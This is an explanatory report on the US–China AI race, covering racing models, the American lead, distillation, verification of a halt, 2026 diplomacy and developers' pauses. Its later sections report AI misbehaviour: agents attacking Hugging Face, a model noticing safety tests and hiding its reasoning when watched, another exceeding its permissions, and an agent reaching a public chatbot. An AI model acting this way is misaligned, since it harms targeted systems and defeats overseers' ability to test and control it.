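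In the model, tension between states raises the risk of catastrophe. The technology is the same in both columns, and the only difference is how much the teams care about who wins. Adding competitors usually raises the risk too. With five teams at full enmity and no knowledge of any team's skill, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Knowledge of skill levels raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team gives up as much safety as it needs to hold off the runner-up, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the winner has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Making all skill levels public can still be safer than letting each team know only its own, as the last column shows, because a team that knows it has a comfortable lead doesn't need to gamble.

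These percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that a team at full enmity sees a disaster as no worse than a rival's success, so their teams have no special fear of extinction. States that do fear extinction would be more careful at any level of enmity, but they would still become less careful as enmity grew.

### Cooperation that can break down

In Armstrong's model, teams set their caution once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's technology is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end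 their profits, and the risk can grow as the technology gets further above the threshold. Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

Fudenberg and Koh model a firm whose profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. They sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs.

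Both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when they race together than when they pace together. If the hazard is below this first cutoff, permanent joint pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is above this second cutoff, constant racing can't last, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may settle into either pattern, which makes this a game of trust much like the stag hunt.

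For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support pacing. The cutoffs fall because a firm gives up less growth by advancing only as fast as safety does.

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard lies between the cutoffs and the leading firm slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. An attempt at cooperation therefore doesn't have to be ruinous, although a state that feared conquest would weigh the loss of its lead much more heavily.

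Pacing also has to start before capabilities are too far above the safety threshold. After that, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, so the leader prefers to race on. A developer that plans to slow down only when AI becomes alarming may no longer have a good reason to do so by then.

One way to keep both firms pacing is for each to threaten to race for ever if the other breaks away. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. If new models stay secret for a time before release, a firm can race unnoticed during that time and keep the lead it gains. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives a short period of secrecy but not a long one. This condition matters because frontier companies do keep finished models to themselves for months.

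Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors find knowledge of rivals dangerous. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond when a rival breaks a promise. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when it lets the parties check that an agreement is being kept. Between hostile states with no agreement, it may only show the state that is behind how much risk it must take to catch up.

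The paper is about profit-seeking firms, and the idea that it might apply to the United States and China appears only in a footnote. In its model, safety also improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. If companies moved researchers to safety work when they slowed down, pacing would be more attractive than it is in the model.

### The duty not to inflame the race

When the game is one of trust, what people say about the rival affects which outcome they get. In the invented game with K at 14, suppose a government puts the chance of its rival halting at 80%. This is above the required 71%, so the government should halt. Now suppose a company persuades it that losing would be worth −30 instead of −10. The trust it needs rises to about 88%, and racing becomes its best choice. Lowering its estimate of the chance that the rival halts from 80% to 60% would have the same result. The rival sees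 it racing and races too, which seems to prove that the company was right.

A developer that exaggerates the threat from an enemy or the race itself helps cause the race, and shares responsibility for the danger that follows. This also weakens its appeal to the replaceability argument, since it can't fairly excuse its speed by pointing to a race that it talked others into.

If the danger is small enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma, the states will race with or without exaggeration, but exaggeration can still make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, raising enmity from half to full increases the chance of disaster even though every team is already competing.

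There is some evidence that American companies have done this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think China might feel compelled to try if Americans keep insisting that it already is. They compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies and overstated foreign threats. As early as 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* examined the risks of race talk separately from those of an actual race.

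This evidence is less independent than it looks. Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim that Americans constructed the story, and he also co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article. On the other side, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's head has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan isn't a national programme, but an American official could reasonably worry about it, just as a Chinese official could worry about President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

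The duty allows developers to speak about real threats. A developer with good evidence that a rival state is racing should share that evidence with its own government, because playing the threat down would destroy trust once the truth came out. But the developer should distinguish what the rival can do from what it intends, and state how confident it is about each. It should also admit what it stands to gain if officials believe it, such as lighter regulation or a military contract. If the developer says it is racing only because others are, it should say publicly that it would stop if they did. Otherwise, the other side has little reason to expect that its own restraint would be returned.

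### When a state may be right to race

Some governments have aggressive rivals that won't halt in response to good faith. If the rival is certain to race and K is 14, halting gives −24 and racing gives −14. A state in that position would harm its own citizens by halting, and a developer that helped it to race could defend that choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong case along these lines in 2024. He feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, then use part of it for safety work and negotiate from a position of strength.

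Whether he is right depends first on whether the rival would keep racing if the United States stopped. A rival racing out of fear can look exactly like one racing out of ambition, and a conditional offer to halt is one of the few ways to tell them apart. Such an offer is worth making only if each side could check whether the other had kept to it.

The choice also depends on how bad it would be to come second. Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the winner could dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who think spies would soon erase any lead, and others who think countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. A state can also make defeat less harmful by strengthening its own defences, which would give the rival no new reason to be afraid. If losing were worth −5 instead of −10 in the invented game, the trust needed to halt would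 fall from 71% to 56%.

A real aggressor doesn't justify racing if joining the race adds a lot of danger. When each racer adds 14 to the danger, halting is the better choice even against a rival that will never stop. Anyone who argues for racing therefore has to show that a second programme makes catastrophe only a little more likely.

Whether a lead in AI would be used to improve safety depends on who holds it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it aims for global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. If officials would use the whole lead to get further ahead, racing to obtain it would not improve safety.

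Finally, a rival that expected to lose the race might attack first. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over a technology that still sounds like science fiction. But they think the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and that a race would make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. A government that counts only AI accidents when it estimates K will underestimate the danger of racing.

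## What a slowdown would do to the American lead, and how an agreement could be checked

In the United States, the usual objection to slowing down is that China would carry on and take the lead. That outcome depends on how far ahead American companies are and how much Chinese companies learn from them. If Chinese progress relies heavily on American work, a slowdown in the United States would also give Chinese companies less to copy.

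### The size of the lead

Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of capability. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures are approximate. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145 in November 2025, while OpenAI's o3, released seven months earlier, scored 147. Each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the two models could be equally capable.

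Those scores end in December 2025. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) have been only four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Many strong open models are Chinese, so China may have gained ground, but Epoch's figure doesn't directly compare the two countries. Other estimates vary widely. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality, according to Stanford's AI Index, while David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months.

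A gap in months can also mean two things, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It can mean how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which is what Epoch measures, or how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level, which matters more for a slowdown. The two can differ a great deal. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In Gan's model, this requires about 81% of the follower's initial progress to come from the leader's work. The follower slows down as the gap closes because it has less left to copy.

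Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so his model isn't evidence that the real figure is that high. But it does show why a seven-month lead would not necessarily be gone seven months after a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. That may be too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend on American progress as much as Gan assumes.

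### How much China gains by following

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an analysis of what a slowdown would do to the American lead. It calls the gains from following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. The best-documented kind is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions of this kind. ChinaTalk adds that an Alibaba campaign disclosed in September involved 151 million interactions.

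CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model, others can distil from that model. Distilling from an American model leaves the Chinese company's own chips free for other work, because the American company's computers produce the training data. Followers can also read published research, avoid methods that have already failed, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the original price, and some steal secrets.

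The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, according to an IFP analysis reported by ChinaTalk. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the seven months Epoch observes.

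The match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that distillation accounts for the missing months. Chinese engineers might instead be using their chips better. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and by then the rival would have moved on. IFP had little direct evidence, and War on the Rocks warns that it would be hard to say exactly how much of China's catching up comes from distillation alone.

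### Less computing power or later releases

A government could slow its companies by limiting the computing power they use for research or by making them hold back finished models for testing. The two measures would affect the American lead differently.

Each step up in capability requires several times more computing power, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses much less than half its lead. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving shortens the lead by about 3.25 months. The table applies this rule to IFP's figures to show how long the lead would eventually be if China's computing power stayed the same.

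| Computing power American companies give up | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits of this kind would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. But the rule comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI does the research, having fewer chips also means having fewer researchers, so giving up chips could shrink the lead more.

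Delaying a release may leave the real gap between American and Chinese companies unchanged or even widen it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and Chinese companies match it in October, nine months after it was finished. If the American company instead holds the model until September, and Chinese companies would need 13 months to match it without help, they do so the following February, and the real lead grows to 13 months. To customers, the lead would seem to shrink, because the time between the American release and a matching Chinese model would fall from seven months to five.

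This example is close to the best case. Chinese companies could still learn from older models, and they could copy the new one once it was released in September. Someone could steal it before then. Delaying release also does nothing about the dangers of developing the model.

American companies are trying to stop distillation without delaying releases. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. However, both companies assessed their own defences, and a grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. If the defences worked, the American lead might grow towards 13 months, which would leave more room for limits on computing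 power. Release delays would then do less to protect the lead, because there would be less distillation for them to interrupt.

The defences against distillation are weakest for programming. A customer's own computer often runs the commands that a coding model issues, so a distiller can still record them. According to ChinaTalk, programming is also where China has benefited most from following American work and where its gap with the United States is smallest. Most AI research is programming, so a purely American limit on automated research could be the riskiest kind of slowdown. If American companies gave up a twofold speed-up for a year while Chinese companies had one, China would make two years' progress at the old pace while the United States made one, enough to erase a seven-month lead. Chinese companies probably couldn't manage the full speed-up with weaker models and fewer chips, but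 even a partial one would narrow the lead.

Gan finds another danger in slowing down unilaterally. In his scenario, a monthly risk ceiling and a required wait before using a new model for research each make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems of its own. Spreading the delay over the whole period avoids much of this.

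ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate without waiting for China to agree. The evidence supports this fairly well if regulation means delaying releases by some months or giving up perhaps half of the computing power used for research, but it doesn't support an indefinite halt by one country.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It describes two futures. In one, governments tighten controls on chips, disrupt distillation and speed up the use of AI in democracies, which then set the rules for the technology. In the other, they leave loopholes open, Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead, and the Chinese government uses the best models for automated repression.

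The paper emphasizes chips most. It cites an analysis that Huawei's total AI computing output would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that a close race makes both governments and companies less cautious. Chinese companies already publish less about safety. As of last year, only three of 13 leading ones had released any safety evaluation results. In an American government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

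The proposals in Anthropic's paper would mostly slow China or spread the use of existing AI. None of them requires American companies to train the next model sooner, so a person could accept the whole paper and still want a slowdown. A lead of 18 months would make it much easier for the United States to slow down without falling behind, but it is less clear whether anyone would use the lead that way.

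The record so far gives little reason to expect the United States to use its lead to slow down. American companies have been ahead since 2023, and their leaders have mostly treated the lead as something to extend. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors uses about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States was obviously ahead and must stay ahead (Frudd, *Bessent*, Epoch Times, 2026). The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a mixed precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The United States kept building bombs throughout the negotiations and had well over 100 by the time the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

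One difficulty is that no American company can use the whole lead over China on its own. If OpenAI is seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival but six weeks ahead of Anthropic, it can pause for only six weeks before Anthropic catches up. To use the whole lead for caution, American companies would have to slow down together.

Chinese officials describe securing an American lead as a way of excluding other countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes both forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. It also calls for developers to keep AI under human control. China has an obvious interest in buying better chips, and its own record of censorship and surveillance gives other countries a reason to worry. But if Anthropic's policy worked, Chinese leaders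 would have good reason to think that an agreement to stop would keep their country in second place.

### How companies and politicians use the race against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines how talk of a race affects domestic laws. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win "Regulation Sacrifice". His examples include Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The following month, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to stay ahead of China, but the ban never became law.

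He argues that the sacrifice achieves none of what its supporters promise. A technical lead doesn't last, as the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Rules needn't slow innovation, just as environmental standards didn't ruin the car industry. Deregulation makes a country less secure, because it removes safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually systems that nobody can control.

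The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small percentage can separate one generation of models from the next. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only about 5% higher than DeepSeek's best model on Epoch's index. That was a gap of seven points, and Epoch treats eight as roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison with cars also has limits. Many rules, such as a duty to report incidents, would take up very little of a developer's time, but requiring six months of testing before release would delay the release.

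The best reply to Abiri is that he goes too far when he treats a lead of a few months as hardly worth having. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and says that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to exploit those bugs before anyone fixed them. But the Firefox case doesn't help the opponents of regulation. Firefox's developers benefited because Anthropic restricted access to the model and gave them time to fix the bugs, which is close to what a release rule would require.

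### How inspectors could check a halt

A joint halt would remove the fear of losing the lead only if each side could see that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement for this purpose and presented it at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped dangerous training and research, possibly for decades.

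The proposed agreement relies on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

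The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by coalition authorities, and smaller runs would remain unrestricted. These limits are strict, since DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times the upper one. The rule on chips makes them harder to evade. At 40% of their top speed at standard precision, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, though only 18 days to reach 10²². A secret project would therefore need many more chips to break the ban within a few months, and inspectors would be more likely to find them.

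Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips in declared data centres were doing. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant devices that can show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Until such devices exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Newer training methods make the two uses harder to tell apart, because a model learns from a huge number of its own attempts, and producing those attempts looks much like answering customers.

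Better algorithms are an even harder problem, because they let a training run of 10²⁴ operations produce a more capable model. The agreement would therefore also ban some research. Inspectors can count chips, but they could miss a small group that works out a better algorithm on paper and uses it only after the agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets, that some parts of the agreement could help authoritarian governments, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also concede that the political will for an agreement doesn't currently exist.

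Governments can develop much of the technology for verifying a halt before they agree to one. IFP wants CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would test monitoring devices on real hardware and coordinate construction of one data centre that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's help. All of this work would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to a halt, since companies also need to know whether anyone is misusing their chips.

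### Why a long pause gets harder to police

The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and start again in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips, and train models only in audited data centres. Gan asks how long a pause like this could last if companies went on installing new chips.

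Gan worries that the country behind could secretly resume development during a pause and catch up before the leader responds. Suppose both countries stop with the follower six months behind. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, so the leader would have most of a year to discover the cheating and respond. But in Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. After two years each country has 16 times as much, which makes research about four times as fast at the same level of capability. The follower could then catch up in 5.7 months, even though neither country had improved its models during the pause.

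With less time to respond, inspectors have to catch cheating sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive. Cooperation can last as long as sufficient monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Verified safety research by both countries extends the limit to month 25, because it makes cooperation more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months, longer than any of these limits.

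Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and they rest on assumed national payoffs. He also assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that time shrank as well, the agreement could fail sooner. But whatever the exact figures, a pause that freezes models while data centres keep growing becomes easier to break each year. Limiting the number of new chips or making inspections cheaper would slow this process. Negotiators could also schedule reviews before the time to respond became too short, rather than promise five years at the outset.

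His results give some support to Anthropic's claim that talks go better when the United States has a large advantage. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But China would have to agree to stop while it is behind, and a country that expects to catch up has little reason to do that. If the United States waited until its lead was large enough to make monitoring easy, China might no longer want to sign.

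### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The 2026 talks between the US and China covered accidents and military use, but not the pace of AI development. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive and described them as part of trade talks. Later that week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where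 the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging test methods would be more useful for pacing than an alert after something had gone wrong, because two countries that test models in the same way could later agree that a particular result would require both to slow down.

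By mid-November, the American and Chinese governments had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need a law or system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

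Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a passage of Xinhua's account in which Xi speaks more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, in terms much like those of the 2023 initiative. President Biden and Xi did put a narrower commitment in writing in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

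The new understanding is broader but much vaguer. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets is "involved" in the decision, and neither government has defined a major operation. There is also no way to check compliance. Chip inspectors couldn't help, because the same computer can be used to advise a general or to control a drone.

Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). At the summit, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Afterwards, Frudd reports, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted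 moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, as long as the rules didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value.

IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. As a small first step, each government could open one data centre to the other's engineers for a month to see whether they can tell training from ordinary use. Neither country would have to slow down for this, and both would learn whether a promise to slow down could be checked.

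## What AI developers did about pace in 2026

No agreement between governments required companies to slow down in 2026, so any slowdown had to come from the companies themselves. Several paused part of their work for a few weeks, while their main rivals mostly continued. The year is therefore a limited test of the claim that no company can slow down alone.

### The employees' letter

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made that claim in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for international work on ways to slow automated AI research. Axios reports that they blamed "intense competitive pressure".

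The employees who signed the letter weren't asking anyone to stop. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow it is a good response. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it might make sense for American rules to come before the international effort the employees wanted.

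OpenAI helped with the wording of the staff letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it from their official accounts, so the staff were hardly defying their employers. Altman said the same day that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" itself against new capabilities. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the companies were willing to say, but saying it required very little of them.

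### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI first paused some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman told reporters that the breach had forced the company to pause model training. Business Today quoted Brockman as saying that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work.

OpenAI then found that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), that pause ended on 28 August. OpenAI had also paused another kind of training for two weeks, on models it was preparing for release.

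OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Rodriguez reports that the model detected that it was being tested in about half of the safety tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. On the day the release began, Altman told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that rapid progress, more than any single incident, called for extreme care.

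The August pause gave OpenAI useful time to improve its security. But testing does little to inform the decision to release a model if the company will release it whatever the testers find.

OpenAI stopped again in September. Its statement of 30 November says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". The statement doesn't say how long the pause lasted or what that cost was. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

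OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. This is probably the year's clearest case of a test result stopping a release. Even so, the company had a successor by 22 November, when it was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, though some of their training may have come before the pause.

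Rodriguez points to another limit on OpenAI's restraint. Since 2025, the company's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so how careful OpenAI is can depend on its least careful serious rival.

### Amodei's September plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. He thought even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

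His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The second step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wanted governments to grant limited exemptions for safety work. He preferred checkpoints to a fixed-length pause, so that a model that reached a set level of capability could advance only with evidence that it was safe. For the third step, he listed four possible levels of agreement: a ban on uses such as designing biological weapons, safety assessments before release, limits on self-improvement,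 and a general limit on pace. He thought the first two were more achievable.

Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

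Zuckerberg disagreed more openly. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and gave Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example. In his view, each company can judge its own products. This is a reasonable way to handle a faulty product, but it does nothing about a race in which every model is sound enough to release and each one speeds up development of the next.

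President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto also quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Both governments had thus dismissed the plan, whose third step needs their agreement.

Trump did accept some self-regulation. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) and other reports, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits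 how fast a company may develop AI.

The Tribune cites a Washington Post report from the autumn that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security weren't good enough by January. OpenAI's delay, by contrast, came after things had gone wrong. Anthropic also delayed before training began, when a delay postpones the most risk.

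Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei concedes that it will make up some of the lost time.

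Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan website. The article quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China.

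Google did not wait, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same article. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### A waiting period and a checkpoint in law

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, and his November essay proposes five elements for a federal law. Companies would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two elements concern speed.

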